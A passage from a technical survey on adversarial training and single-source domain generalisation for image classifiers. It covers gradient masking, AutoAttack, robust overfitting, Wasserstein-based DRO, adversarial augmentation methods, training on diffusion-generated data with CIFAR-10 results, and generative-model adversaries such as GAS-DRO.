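Adversarial training greatly improved accuracy under attack on MNIST, where a network with ordinary training got 99.2% of clean images right but only 6.4% after FGSM. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training reached 95.2% on clean images, about eight points more than adversarial training, and later theorems explain part of this gap. The protection also depended on the limit used in training, which was 0.3 for MNIST. The adversarially trained network's accuracy dropped sharply once the attack could go slightly beyond that.

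Adversarial training needs a larger network than ordinary training, because the decision boundary has to go around a box of inputs for each example. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks on MNIST against PGD, the networks predicted the same class for every image, even though ordinary training made them accurate.

### Gradient masking and weak attacks

Measured robust accuracy depends on the attack. An image counts as robust if the attack fails, but a better attack might have succeeded. Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, therefore describe the result of any attack as an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. Certification methods give a lower bound by proving that no allowed perturbation changes the prediction. A weak attack can give an upper bound far above the true value. The CIFAR-10 network above had 86.0% accuracy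 on perturbations computed for an ordinary network, 64.2% on those computed for an independently trained copy, and 45.8% on those computed using its own gradients.

Gradient masking makes this problem worse. It occurs when adversarial inputs exist but the model's gradients are of little use for finding them. In the linear example, a limit of 0.3 lets an attack reduce the margin by 0.9, from 0.8 to −0.1, so the classifier misclassifies the input. Multiplying both weights by 1,000 leaves the classifier's decisions unchanged but raises the margin at the original input to 800, where the gradient of the logistic loss is proportional to about exp(−800). Standard computer arithmetic rounds this to zero, so FGSM doesn't move the input and the classifier wrongly appears robust.

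Training against a weak attack can also lead to false robustness. Mądry and colleagues found that when the limit on perturbation size was large, networks trained on FGSM perturbations learned to recognise the narrow set of patterns FGSM produces. These networks did poorly on clean images and had no robustness to PGD. This is known as label leaking, because the attack uses the true label to compute the perturbation, so the network can learn to infer the label from the perturbation.

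One earlier result reported 70% accuracy with a limit of 0.7, but the only test was FGSM. No classifier could be that accurate against every attack within this limit, because changing each pixel value by at most 0.5 is enough to turn any image into the same uniform grey, on which a classifier can do no better than guess.

For these reasons, researchers now usually evaluate defences with a suite of attacks. The most common suite is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020. It counts an image as robust only if every attack fails. Some of the attacks follow the model's gradients, while others only query its outputs and so still work when the gradients are useless.

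Croce and Hein also proposed an attack loss that is harder to mask. For a correctly classified image, it uses the gap between the highest and second-highest class scores, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest. Multiplying every score by 1,000 leaves this ratio unchanged. AutoAttack has fixed settings, so authors cannot weaken it by choosing too few steps. Its result is still an upper bound on robust accuracy, because an attack designed for a particular defence may find errors that AutoAttack misses.

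### Robust overfitting

After a certain point in adversarial training, robust accuracy often keeps rising on the training images while falling on test images, which is called robust overfitting. A steady fall in the loss on perturbed training images therefore doesn't show that the network will resist perturbations of new ones. In ordinary training (ERM), test accuracy usually levels off or improves slightly at this stage, so a schedule that works well for ERM can be much too long for adversarial training.

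A likely reason is that adversarial training requires the network to fit a region around every image instead of a single point. A large network can memorise these regions without learning a rule that holds around other images, just as it can memorise 56 waterbirds on land. Stronger attacks in training do not solve this, because they only search the same regions more thoroughly.

The usual remedy is to stop training early, at the version with the highest robust accuracy on validation images. Accuracy on clean images may still be rising at that point, so it is a poor guide to when to stop. Comparing the best version of one method with the last version of another can also be misleading. More training images also help, and researchers have used generative models to supply them.

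### From a radius to a penalty

Adversarial training is a form of distributionally robust optimization (DRO), as Bai and colleagues explain. Its uncertainty set is a Wasserstein ball in which the distance between two distributions is the furthest that any example has to move to turn one into the other. In more common Wasserstein balls, the radius limits an average, so an attack can move some examples beyond the radius if it moves others less. Suppose one image has to move 0.1 before the model misclassifies it and another has to move 0.3. An attack limited to 0.2 on each image can cause only the first error, but an attack limited to an average move of 0.2 can cause both.

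The average makes the inner maximisation harder because all the examples share one budget. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, avoid the shared budget by replacing the radius with a penalty. Let c(z, z₀) be the cost of moving an example from z₀ to z, and W(P, P0) the Wasserstein distance based on that cost. Instead of limiting this distance, the inner maximisation subtracts γ times the distance from the expected loss:

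maximise over P: E_P[ℓ(θ; z)] − γW(P, P0)

Choosing P amounts to choosing a destination z for each starting point z₀. (A destination may be a random mixture of points, but a mixture cannot beat its best point.) With these choices, the quantity to maximise is the average over P0 of ℓ(θ; z) − γc(z, z₀). No term in this average connects the destinations of two different examples, so each search can run on its own. The result is the average over P0 of

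φ(z₀) = the maximum over z of [ℓ(θ; z) − γc(z, z₀)]

This replaces a search over distributions with a small search for each training example, much like the search in PGD. Unlike PGD, it can move an example any distance if the increase in loss outweighs the penalty for the move.

Suppose the penalty for moving an example is γ times half the squared distance, and the loss has a gradient of 3 in one dimension. If the loss is close to linear, moving the example by d raises the loss by about 3d and incurs a penalty of γd²/2. With γ = 6, the penalised gain is 3d − 3d², which is highest at d = 0.5. There, the loss rises by 1.5 and the penalty is 0.75, leaving a penalised gain of 0.75. For a general gradient g, the best move is g/γ, the linearised loss rises by g²/γ, and the penalised gain is g²/(2γ). With the same γ, an example with a gradient of 1 would move only 0.17, so the procedure moves examples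 further where the loss is steeper.

Sinha and colleagues use the result that the worst-case loss over a ball of radius r equals the minimum over γ of γr plus the average of φ. With the same numbers, and a gradient of 3 for every example, γ = 6 moves each example by 0.5, at an average cost of 0.125. For a ball of radius 0.125, the formula gives a rise of 6 × 0.125 + 0.75 = 1.5, which is the full rise in the loss. Any other γ gives a valid but looser bound.

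Real losses are curved, and the curvature affects whether the search works. Suppose moving an example by d raises the loss by 3d + hd²/2, where h is the curvature. With γ = 6, the penalised gain is 3d − (6 − h)d²/2. If h = 2, the best move is 0.75 and the gain is 1.125. If h is above 6, the gain has no maximum, and the search moves the example ever further away. As long as γ exceeds the greatest curvature of the loss, the penalised loss has a single peak, which gradient ascent finds quickly. Sinha and colleagues prove that training then converges at the same rate as ordinary training on a smooth loss, although each run takes five to ten times as long.

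Sinha and colleagues claim the guarantee only for small to moderate robustness, since a large γ means a small radius. The guarantee also requires a smooth loss, but most networks use ReLU units, which have a kink at zero. Finding the worst perturbation for such a network is NP-hard, meaning no known method does it efficiently in every case, so Sinha and colleagues recommend smoother units.

### Fictitious domains from a single source

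So far, the distance between two images has meant the distance between their pixel values. That suits imperceptible attacks but not most natural shifts. For example, adding colour to a greyscale digit changes thousands of pixel values but leaves the digit the same. *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation* (Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues, 2018) therefore measures the distance between the network's internal features. A domain is a source of data with its own look, such as house numbers photographed from the street. Volpi and colleagues trained their network on one domain and tested it on others from which they had no training data.

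The features are the outputs of the last hidden layer. The cost of moving an example is half the squared distance between its old and new features, or infinity if its label changes. This rules out, for example, turning a 3 labelled "3" into an 8 labelled "8", but the search can still produce an image that looks like an 8 and is labelled "3". In practice, the algorithm copies the original label and uses the feature distance to keep the image recognisable.

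Volpi and colleagues' algorithm alternates between training and searching:

1. Train the network on the current dataset for a fixed number of updates (100 for digits).
2. Draw n examples from the dataset, which may include altered examples from earlier rounds.
3. With the network fixed, change each example by gradient ascent on its loss minus γ times its feature cost (15 steps for digits).
4. Add the altered examples to the dataset, with their labels, and return to step 1.
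5. After K rounds, train the network further on everything collected.

This dataset keeps the original images and every altered copy, whereas PGD training discards its perturbed images after each update. Each round can start from the previous round's images, so the examples can move further from the source than they would in a single search.

The formula for the penalised gain shows what this does to a classifier. For the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient in the features is the difference between two vectors. One is the average of the final-layer weights of all classes, weighted by the predicted probabilities, and the other is the weight vector of the correct class. For a large γ, the search therefore adds roughly the squared length of this difference, divided by 2γ, to the loss. The addition is close to zero when the network is confident and correct, and larger when it is unsure. (Volpi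 and colleagues print 1/γ instead of 1/(2γ) in their theorem. In the example above, that would give 1.5, which is the rise in loss before subtracting the penalty. Their proof has the correct factor of 2 in its last step.)

Nobody knows in advance how far the new domain will be from the source, so there is no obvious way to choose γ. Volpi and colleagues train seven models with values of γ from 1 down to 0.000001. For each test image, they use the model that is most confident in its prediction. They call this a heuristic, and it doesn't directly apply to tasks such as labelling every pixel of a street scene.

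The digit models were trained on 10,000 MNIST images and tested on SVHN (photographed house numbers), MNIST-M (MNIST digits on coloured backgrounds), SYN (computer-generated digits) and USPS (handwritten digits from US mail). The table gives results for single models with γ = 1.

| Accuracy (%) | SVHN | MNIST-M | SYN | USPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 28.3 | 54.8 | 40.6 | 78.9 |
| One round of augmentation | 28.4 | 55.7 | 41.8 | 77.8 |
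| Four rounds of augmentation | 33.5 | 58.4 | 44.1 | 76.8 |

Accuracy improved by about four to five points on the three sets that look least like MNIST, but only after several rounds. On USPS, which looks much like MNIST, accuracy was below the ERM figure for all 44 combinations of γ and K that Volpi and colleagues tried, although mostly by no more than the variation between runs. They attribute this to the search for the worst case, which does not explore domains close to the source. The forecast of 0.3 in the earlier worked example had the same weakness.

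The value of γ made surprisingly little difference. As γ varied across ten orders of magnitude, accuracy on SVHN after four rounds stayed between 30.4% and 34.6%, with no clear trend. The limit of 15 ascent steps probably restricts the search more than the penalty does. The smallest values of γ are also almost certainly below the curvature of the loss, where the theory no longer applies, so for those values the method is best judged by its test results.

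Volpi and colleagues also compared their method of training on simulated worst cases with a domain adaptation algorithm that uses unlabelled target images. The algorithm did clearly better on USPS and slightly better on MNIST-M, but worse on SYN.

The second set of tests used SYNTHIA, a collection of computer-generated street scenes with different towns, seasons and weather. The task is to label every pixel as road, building, car and so on. The score for each class is the overlap between the predicted and true areas divided by their combined area, and the table gives the mean over classes and over five weather and lighting conditions.

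| Training scenes | Test scenes | ERM | With augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway at night | New York-like city | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Highway at night | Old European town | 14.5 | 23.0 |
| New York-like city at night | Highway | 14.5 | 19.7 |
| New York-like city at night | Old European town | 23.0 | 24.7 |
| New York-like city in spring | Highway | 15.8 | 13.5 |
| New York-like city in spring | Old European town | 24.6 | 22.2 |

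The gains were largest for models trained on highway scenes at night. Volpi and colleagues suggest that ordinary training on night scenes biases a model strongly towards darkness, and that the altered images counteract this. For models trained on city scenes in spring, augmentation made the results worse in both test locations. Even the improved scores were low, so these models were far from usable outside their training scenes.

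### Moving further from the source

Qiao, Zhao and Peng (2020), in *Learning to Learn Single Domain Generalization*, found that measuring distance in features keeps the generated images too close to the source. The loss depends on an image only through its features, so changes that don't affect the features can't raise the loss. Changes that raise the loss must move the features, and the penalty limits that movement.

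The M-ADA method adds a reward for altered images that look unlike the source images. It measures this with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. An autoencoder trained only on source images reconstructs similar images well and unusual ones badly. M-ADA therefore searches for images that maximise the classifier's loss, minus a multiple of the feature distance, plus a multiple β of the reconstruction error. The uncertainty set becomes the distributions that are close to the source in features but at least a certain distance away in pixels. Adding the reconstruction term increased the distance between the source and the altered images from 0.032 to 0.078.

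At each step, M-ADA also makes a trial update on the source images and measures the trial model's loss on every fictitious domain. The real update then lowers both the source loss and these losses. This is a form of meta-learning, since it favours parameters from which learning on the source also helps on other domains. M-ADA produces one model instead of seven, which reduces the total number of parameters from 31.9 million to 4.5 million.

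Peng, Qiao and Zhao (2021), in *Out-of-Domain Generalization from a Single Source*, replaced the autoencoder with a small network that learns how much random noise to add to the features at each layer. Their version also blends the original and altered features, and softens some of the labels so that they no longer put all the probability on one class. Training took 16.4 minutes instead of 23.7. The digit results of these two works, again with 10,000 MNIST images for training, were as follows:

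| Accuracy (%) | SVHN | MNIST-M | SYN | USPS | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 27.8 | 52.7 | 39.7 | 76.9 | 49.3 |
| Method of Volpi and colleagues | 35.5 | 60.4 | 45.3 | 77.3 | 54.6 |
| M-ADA | 42.6 | 67.9 | 49.0 | 78.5 | 59.5 |
| Method of Peng and colleagues | 43.3 | 67.4 | 57.1 | 77.4 | 61.3 |

The loss of accuracy on USPS did not recur in these runs, where the method of Volpi and colleagues scored 0.3 points above ERM. The safest conclusion is that worst-case training gives little or no benefit on a domain close to the source. Methods that pull together the features of images in the same class showed the opposite pattern. One of them reached 93.2% on USPS but scored below ERM on the other three sets.

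Qiao and colleagues removed the parts of M-ADA one at a time. Mean accuracy fell from 59.5% to 55.4% without the reconstruction term, close to the older method, but only to 58.7% without the feature penalty and 58.6% without meta-learning. So most of the gain came from making images less like the source, and the constraint meant to preserve their meaning mattered little on this task. The later improvement to 61.3% came entirely from SYN, as the mean over the other three sets fell slightly.

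M-ADA also did well on CIFAR-10-C, which applies 19 artificial corruptions, such as fog, blur and noise, to the CIFAR-10 test images. At the highest severity, mean accuracy was 56.1% for ERM, 58.3% for the method of Volpi and colleagues and 65.6% for M-ADA. M-ADA raised accuracy from 25.7% to 45.2% under impulse noise (scattered extreme pixel values), but lowered it from 36.9% to 29.7% on images with reduced contrast. On SYNTHIA, it beat ERM by only two to four points.

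The digit results are harder to interpret because Qiao and colleagues chose the number of fictitious domains (three) and the value of β that gave the best accuracy. If they measured this accuracy on the four test sets, they relied on test labels that a real user would not have. The number of domains mattered because accuracy fell when they used more than three, which they attribute to too many adversarial images making training unstable.

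### The approach in 2025 and 2026

Adversarial augmentation is still a standard baseline for training on a single domain, but recent work treats the short distance it moves examples as a known weakness. *Adversarial Data Augmentation for Single Domain Generalization via Lyapunov Exponent-Guided Optimization* (2025) argues that adversarial examples often contain only localised changes, so training explores too few parameter settings. Its method keeps the perturbations but controls how sensitive the model is to them using the Lyapunov exponent, a measure from chaos theory of how fast small differences grow.

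Heidari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bi-Level Optimization for Single Domain Generalization*, describe the problem as a lottery in which a model does well if the new domain resembles the augmented data and badly otherwise. They also review how the search has moved away from individual pixels. Some methods perturb the statistics of a network's features, which carry much of an image's style. Another method, AdvST, searches over the settings of ordinary image transformations, so a person might have chosen any transformation it finds.

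Heidari and colleagues create domains by applying fixed groups of transformations, such as blurring or shifting the colours, to all the source images, rather than by using an adversary. A second network summarises a batch of images from one domain and uses the summary to rescale the classifier's features, much as adaptive risk minimisation uses a batch from one writer. The method uses small adversarial perturbations only in an additional loss term, which keeps the classifier's predictions stable around each source image. Heidari and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on the usual benchmarks.

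*Adversarial Domain Prompt Tuning and Generation for Single Domain Generalization* (2026) acknowledges that adversarial augmentation can be highly effective, but argues that it cannot cover styles far from the source. For example, small changes that raise a classifier's loss are unlikely to turn a photograph into a sketch. The paper instead uses a text-to-image model to generate a wider range of domains. All three of these criticisms come from researchers proposing competing methods, but they are consistent with the 2020 experiments, in which most of M-ADA's gain came from pushing images further from the source.

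## Adding large amounts of generated data to adversarial training

Adding training images is one remedy for robust overfitting. By 2021, the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 65.9% with extra training photographs from the web collection 80 Million Tiny Images, and 57.1% without them. That collection is no longer available because it contained offensive images. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) replaced the extra photographs with samples from a generative model trained only on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images.

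The generator in this approach imitates the nominal distribution P0 and does not search for hard cases. The only adversarial part is the small perturbation that training adds to each image afterwards.

### The recipe

1. Train a generative model on the training set. Most recent work uses a diffusion model, which makes an image by removing noise in many small steps.
2. Sample a large number of images, from one million to several hundred million, and store them.
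3. Label the samples. Gowal and colleagues used an ordinary classifier that was 95.7% accurate on test images. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, instead asked the diffusion model for an image of a particular class and used that class as the label.
4. Fill each training batch with real and generated images in a fixed ratio.
5. Perturb every image in the batch, real or generated, with PGD, update the network, and return to step 4.

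If α is the share of real images and ŷ(x) is the label of a generated image x, the objective is

minimise over θ: α × [average over real (x, y) of max over δ of ℓ(θ; x + δ, y)] + (1 − α) × [average over generated x of max over δ of ℓ(θ; x + δ, ŷ(x))]

Setting α to 1 gives ordinary adversarial training. Many of these networks use TRADES, a variant that adds the loss on the unperturbed image to β times the KL divergence between the network's predictions before and after the perturbation. A larger β puts more emphasis on stable predictions and less on clean accuracy.

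An epoch still contains 50,000 images no matter how many have been generated, so adding generated data does not make an epoch slower. With 30% real images, each epoch contains 15,000 real and 35,000 generated images. Over 400 epochs, the network trains on each real image 120 times and on each of a million generated images 14 times.

*Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021), an early test of how to mix real and generated images, found that a million diffusion images alone gave better robust accuracy than the 50,000 real images alone. The best mixture beat the real images alone by 6.3 points. Wang and colleagues got their best results with 30% real images when they had a million generated ones. With five million, 20% beat 30% in all three comparisons, but by no more than 0.2 points, which is close to the variation between repeated runs. *Raising the Bar for Certified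 Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) also settled on 30% real images for networks with provable robustness. Worse generators need a larger share of real images.

### Why samples from the same training set can help

A generator trained on 50,000 images has no other source of information about what a horse looks like, so it may seem odd that its samples help. Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, offer an explanation. They call an approximation of the real data distribution, such as a generator's output, a proxy distribution, and they measure robustness as the average distance from an input to the nearest one that the classifier gets wrong. For a classifier trained on proxy samples,

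robustness on real data ≥ robustness on the training sample − generalisation penalty − shift penalty

The generalisation penalty is the gap between the training sample and fresh data from the proxy distribution. The shift penalty is the gap between the proxy distribution and the real one.

Sehwag and colleagues prove that the shift penalty is at most the conditional Wasserstein distance, which is the Wasserstein distance between the real and generated images of each class, averaged over the classes. The proof assumes that both distributions contain the classes in the same proportions. The bound holds because moving an image by some distance cannot change its distance to the nearest error by more than that amount. For example, if the nearest error is 0.5 away from generated images on average and the two distributions are 0.2 apart, the average for real images is at least 0.3. If the distributions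 were 0.5 or more apart, the bound would guarantee nothing. The bound also applies to an average distance, so it does not directly give the robust accuracy at a fixed limit.

Training only on real images involves no shift penalty, but the generalisation penalty is large. When Wang and colleagues did this, the network's robust accuracy at the end of training was nearly 60 points higher on the training images than on test images. A generator can produce as many samples as the designer wants, which reduces the generalisation penalty but introduces some shift penalty. This is worthwhile if the generator is good enough.

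The next table shows how the number of samples affects a medium-sized network trained for 400 epochs. The attack is AutoAttack, limited to changing each colour value by at most 8, as is usual for CIFAR-10.

| Generated images | Robust accuracy with early stopping (%) | Robust accuracy at the last epoch (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4 | 45.3 |
| 100,000 | 58.9 | 53.4 |
| 500,000 | 62.8 | 62.8 |
| 1 million | 63.4 | 63.5 |
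| 50 million | 64.5 | 64.5 |

Robust overfitting had disappeared by 500,000 images, and further images added little at this training length. However, they made longer training worthwhile. In another set of runs with 20 million generated images, increasing training from 400 to 2,400 epochs raised robust accuracy from 63.8% to 67.3%.

Gowal and colleagues checked whether generated images copy the training set by finding each one's nearest neighbour among training images, test images and other generated images. With an ideal generator, each group would supply a third of the nearest neighbours. For a diffusion model, 29% were training images and 29% were test images. For mixup, a standard augmentation that blends pairs of training images, the figures were 90% and 4%. This may be why mixup does little for robustness.

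Even very unrealistic samples can help. Gowal and colleagues fitted a Gaussian distribution to the pixels of each class and drew a million extremely blurry images from it. Mixing these with 80% real images raised robust accuracy by 0.9 points. According to their theory, generated data can help a network with unlimited capacity even if its distribution doesn't match P0, as long as it gives some probability to every region of realistic images, the labels of realistic images are correct, and the generator doesn't produce images that are adversarial to the labelling classifier. A network with limited capacity uses some of that capacity on unrealistic images, so it needs a generator closer to P0.

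### Choosing a generator

The usual measure of a generator's quality is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of a standard network's features on generated and real images; lower is better. Within one diffusion model, FID predicted robustness well. When Wang and colleagues cut the number of denoising steps from 20 to 5, FID worsened from 1.8 to 35.5 and robust accuracy fell from 63.4% to 57.8%.

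FID is less reliable for comparing different kinds of generator. In Gowal and colleagues' experiments, StyleGAN2, a generative adversarial network, had a better FID than the diffusion model (2.6 against 3.2), but training on its images gave lower robust accuracy (58.2% against 60.7%).

Sehwag and colleagues propose a measure closer to their theory. A small network can tell real images from generated ones almost perfectly for every generator they tried, so its accuracy can't be used to rank the generators. They therefore train the network to distinguish real from generated images while an adversary perturbs them. If its accuracy drops quickly as the perturbations grow, the two distributions are close. This measure correctly predicted which generators would transfer more robustness, and diffusion models scored best on it.

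### Results on CIFAR-10 from 2021 to 2026

The best published results rose steadily as the generators improved and the training runs grew. With a million images and the same network size, replacing Gowal and colleagues' diffusion model with a newer one raised robust accuracy from 60.7% to 63.4%. About 0.9 points of that gain came from generating images by class instead of labelling them afterwards. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) then used 300 million images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) used fewer images but also trained on the diffusion model's internal representations.

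All results below measure robustness to AutoAttack or a slightly stronger suite of attacks, with the same limit of 8. The GPU hours are estimates from the reported time per epoch.

| Work | Generated images | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier baseline | None | 85.3 | 57.1 | 200 epochs |
| Gowal and colleagues | 1 million | 86.9 | 63.6 | 400 epochs |
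| Gowal and colleagues | 100 million | 88.7 | 66.1 | 2,000 epochs |
| Wang and colleagues | 50 million | 93.3 | 70.7 | 2,000 epochs, about 2,650 A100 hours |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 300 million | – | 74 | Over 10²¹ operations |
| Huang and colleagues | None | 89.2 | 57.7 | 200 epochs, about 27 H100 hours |
| Huang and colleagues | 50 million | 95.1 | 72.0 | 2,000 epochs, about 270 H100 hours |

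Clean accuracy rose along with robust accuracy. The 95.1% clean accuracy in the last row is about what Mądry and colleagues got from ordinary training in 2017, although the best networks trained that way now classify nearly every CIFAR-10 image correctly. The GPU hours are only roughly comparable, since an H100 is faster than an A100 and the networks differ.

RobustBench, the public leaderboard for this task, also uses AutoAttack. It excludes defences that rely on randomness or an optimisation loop at test time, because stronger attacks often break them. The entries that do well therefore use adversarial training.

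### The projected plateau and invalid images

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether more compute would solve the problem. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million images from generators of seven different qualities. To these runs they fitted a formula for the loss on attacked test images:

L = A/N^p + B(1 + F)^q/D^r + E(1 + F)^s

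Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, F is the generator's FID, and the other letters are fitted constants. As N and D grow, the first two terms approach zero and the loss approaches E(1 + F)^s, so some loss remains even with unlimited data from an imperfect generator. With a perfect generator (F = 0), the loss approaches E.

A related fit shows how best to divide compute between network size and number of images. With a good generator, the best use of 100 times more compute is a network about 13 times larger and about 7 times as many images. With the worst generator, it is a network 29 times larger and only 3.5 times as many images, because extra low-quality images help less. Earlier work had not divided its compute well, and Bartoldson and colleagues beat the previous best result with 20% less training compute.

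Bartoldson and colleagues' formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with a perfect generator. They estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 current GPUs. This estimate extrapolates to hundreds of millions of times the compute of their best run, so the exact figure is very uncertain. The formula also covers only one family of networks and one training method, and they expect better architectures and algorithms to help. The conclusion that scaling alone is impractical is more reliable, because it would hold even if the estimate were a thousand times too high.

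Human performance on this test is only about 90%. In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues showed people images that AutoAttack had altered to fool their best network. They estimate that about 10% of attacked images are invalid, meaning that they no longer fit their original label. For example, an image labelled "horse" may no longer look like a horse to people. A classifier that agreed with people would be marked wrong on these images, so the benchmark overstates the gap between networks and people.

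This undermines adversarial training's assumption that the original label still fits the altered image. The theory of Gowal and colleagues also assumes that realistic images with different labels are never within the limit of each other. On CIFAR-10, a limit of 8 seems too large for some images. The search during training uses the same limit, so some training images presumably end up with wrong labels too. Attacks on robust networks are more likely to fool people than attacks on ordinary ones, so the problem may get worse as networks improve.

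### Work in 2025 and 2026

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, studied the effect of scale without adversarial training on generated data. They compared 36 existing image models, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, using attacks that do not need the model's gradients, such as coloured masks, corruptions and changes of artistic style. The attacks' success rate was 3.2 points lower for each tenfold increase in training data and 13.4 points lower for each tenfold increase in model size, but larger models also tended to have more training data, so these figures don't separate the two effects. DINOv2, trained on a curated dataset, did best, slightly ahead of models trained on about 155 times as much data. Adding more data therefore seems to be an inefficient way to gain robustness on its own.

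Huang and colleagues also use the diffusion model's internal features to train the classifier, which requires no additional generated images. A diffusion model learns to recover images from noise, so its features must be robust to small disturbances. For each training image, the method adds a little noise to the unperturbed version, passes it through the frozen diffusion model and records the features. It then trains the classifier to produce similar features from the adversarially perturbed version. A small extra network, used only during training, translates between the two sets of features. On CIFAR-10, this slows training by only about 4%.

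| Generated images | Clean accuracy, standard recipe (%) | Clean accuracy with diffusion features (%) | Robust accuracy, standard recipe (%) | Robust accuracy with diffusion features (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.6 | 89.2 | 55.3 | 57.7 |
| 1 million | 91.1 | 92.3 | 63.4 | 64.1 |
| 20 million | 92.4 | 93.2 | 67.3 | 67.9 |
| 50 million | 94.4 | 95.1 | 71.3 | 72.0 |

The network design is the same within each row but differs between rows. The features helped most without generated images, and added 0.6 to 0.7 points of robust accuracy in the other rows. Most of the progress from 57.7% to 72.0% therefore came from generated images, longer training and a different network. Features from a classifier trained on noisy images lowered robust accuracy, so the noise alone does not explain the benefit.

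In *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025) used less computation by training a small classifier directly on a frozen diffusion model's features, without adversarial training. They reported 46.0% accuracy under AutoAttack for one version. The same version scored only 33.4% against a single gradient attack of a kind that AutoAttack includes. This should have been a warning, since accuracy under a suite of attacks should never be higher than accuracy under one of its own attacks. The method adds random noise to each input, which makes individual gradients unreliable. Huang and colleagues report that an attack designed to allow for this randomness cuts the accuracy to 17.3%.

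### Where the recipe breaks down

The generator needs enough real data to learn from. TinyImageNet has 200 classes with 500 training images each, a tenth as many per class as CIFAR-10. Wang and colleagues found that adding images from a diffusion model trained only on TinyImageNet raised robust accuracy from 21.6% to 23.4%. Using a diffusion model trained on the much larger ImageNet, from which TinyImageNet is drawn, raised it to 31.3%. Much of that second gain probably came from the additional real photographs used to train the generator, which someone with only the small dataset would not have.

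Generated images can improve robustness even when some of their labels are wrong. Gowal and colleagues replaced their labelling classifier with one that was only 74.5% accurate. Robust accuracy fell from 60.7% to 58.2% on a medium-sized network and from 63.6% to 59.8% on a large one, but both networks were still more robust than when trained without generated images. However, random errors on CIFAR-10 may be a mild test. If a generator systematically produced images of one disease when prompted for another, the classifier would learn the same mistake from every batch.

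The method takes a lot of compute for such a small task. With a ten-step attack, each adversarial update takes about nine times as much compute as an ordinary one. By Wang and colleagues' timings, generating 50 million images takes about 440 A100 hours, roughly a sixth of the time needed to train their largest network on them. On ImageNet, Gowal and colleagues gained only 0.9 points from five million generated images. Huang and colleagues, who started from strong pre-trained networks, gained 3 to 5 points from four million, with the perturbation limit reduced to 4.

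The protection also depends on the type of perturbation used in training. All the robust accuracies above are for attacks that limit the change to each colour value separately. Another common type of attack limits the Euclidean length of the whole change. Wang and colleagues trained a large network against this second type, with a length limit of about 0.5 for pixel values between 0 and 1, and its robust accuracy was 84.9%. Huang and colleagues report that Wang and colleagues' large network trained with the per-value limit reached only 69.8% in the same test. That network did slightly worse in that test than a smaller network trained on 20 million images (70.3%), although it was 3.4 points better against attacks with the per-value limit.

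Zimmerli and colleagues found a similar limit with larger changes. They fine-tuned networks on images partly covered by coloured geometric masks, and the networks generalised to new arrangements of the shapes but not to new colours. Generating more images from P0 would not solve this, because the training data would still contain only the old colours.

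## Searching a generative model for the worst plausible distribution

The generators in the previous section imitate P0. Other methods use the generator as the adversary. The inner maximisation adjusts the generator's parameters until its examples have a high loss, and a limit on those parameters is meant to keep the examples plausible.

The motivation for using a generative model is that the distributions in a KL ball around the training sample contain no new inputs, while the usual approximations of a Wasserstein ball include unrealistic ones. Wen and Yang argue that training on unrealistic data makes a model too conservative and lowers its accuracy in average cases.

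On a power grid with a lot of solar power, carbon intensity (the amount of carbon dioxide emitted per unit of electricity) tends to fall around midday and rise in the evening. If an attack on hourly carbon-intensity records is constrained only by a distance limit, it can raise one hour's value and lower the next, which seldom happens on real grids. A generator trained on real days has learned that neighbouring hours move together, so changing its parameters is more likely to produce a day with a later or weaker midday dip.

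### The GAS-DRO training loop

Wen and Yang's method, GAS-DRO (DRO with a generative ambiguity set), uses a diffusion model or a variational autoencoder (VAE) as the adversary. A VAE has an encoder, which compresses an example into a short code, and a decoder, which turns a code back into an example. Let ψ be the generator's parameters, P_ψ the distribution of the examples it produces, and b a budget that the designer chooses. As before, θ stands for the parameters of the model that makes the predictions. The objective is

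minimise over θ the maximum over ψ of E_{P_ψ}[ℓ(θ; x, y)], subject to J(ψ) ≤ b

J(ψ) is the generator's reconstruction loss on real data. For a diffusion model, J is a weighted sum, over all noise levels, of the squared errors in predicting the noise added to real examples. For a VAE, J measures how badly the decoder rebuilds real examples from their codes, with the encoder held fixed.

Training works as follows:

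1. Train the generator on the real data, and keep a copy as a reference.
2. With θ fixed, change ψ to raise the average loss on generated examples minus μJ(ψ), where the multiplier μ sets the price of a high reconstruction loss.
3. Change μ to max(0, μ + η(J(ψ) − b)), where η is a step size. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times.
4. Draw a new dataset from the generator.
5. Update θ to lower the loss on this dataset, and return to step 2.

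The multiplier μ rises when the generator is over budget and falls when it is under budget. In the electricity experiment below, η is 0.01, so exceeding the budget by 0.01 raises μ by only 0.0001. The starting value of μ therefore matters a great deal in a short search.

Step 2 needs the gradient of an average over examples that the generator itself produces. GAS-DRO estimates it with the policy gradient, a technique from reinforcement learning based on the identity

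gradient of E_{P_ψ}[ℓ] = E_{P_ψ}[ℓ × gradient of log P_ψ]

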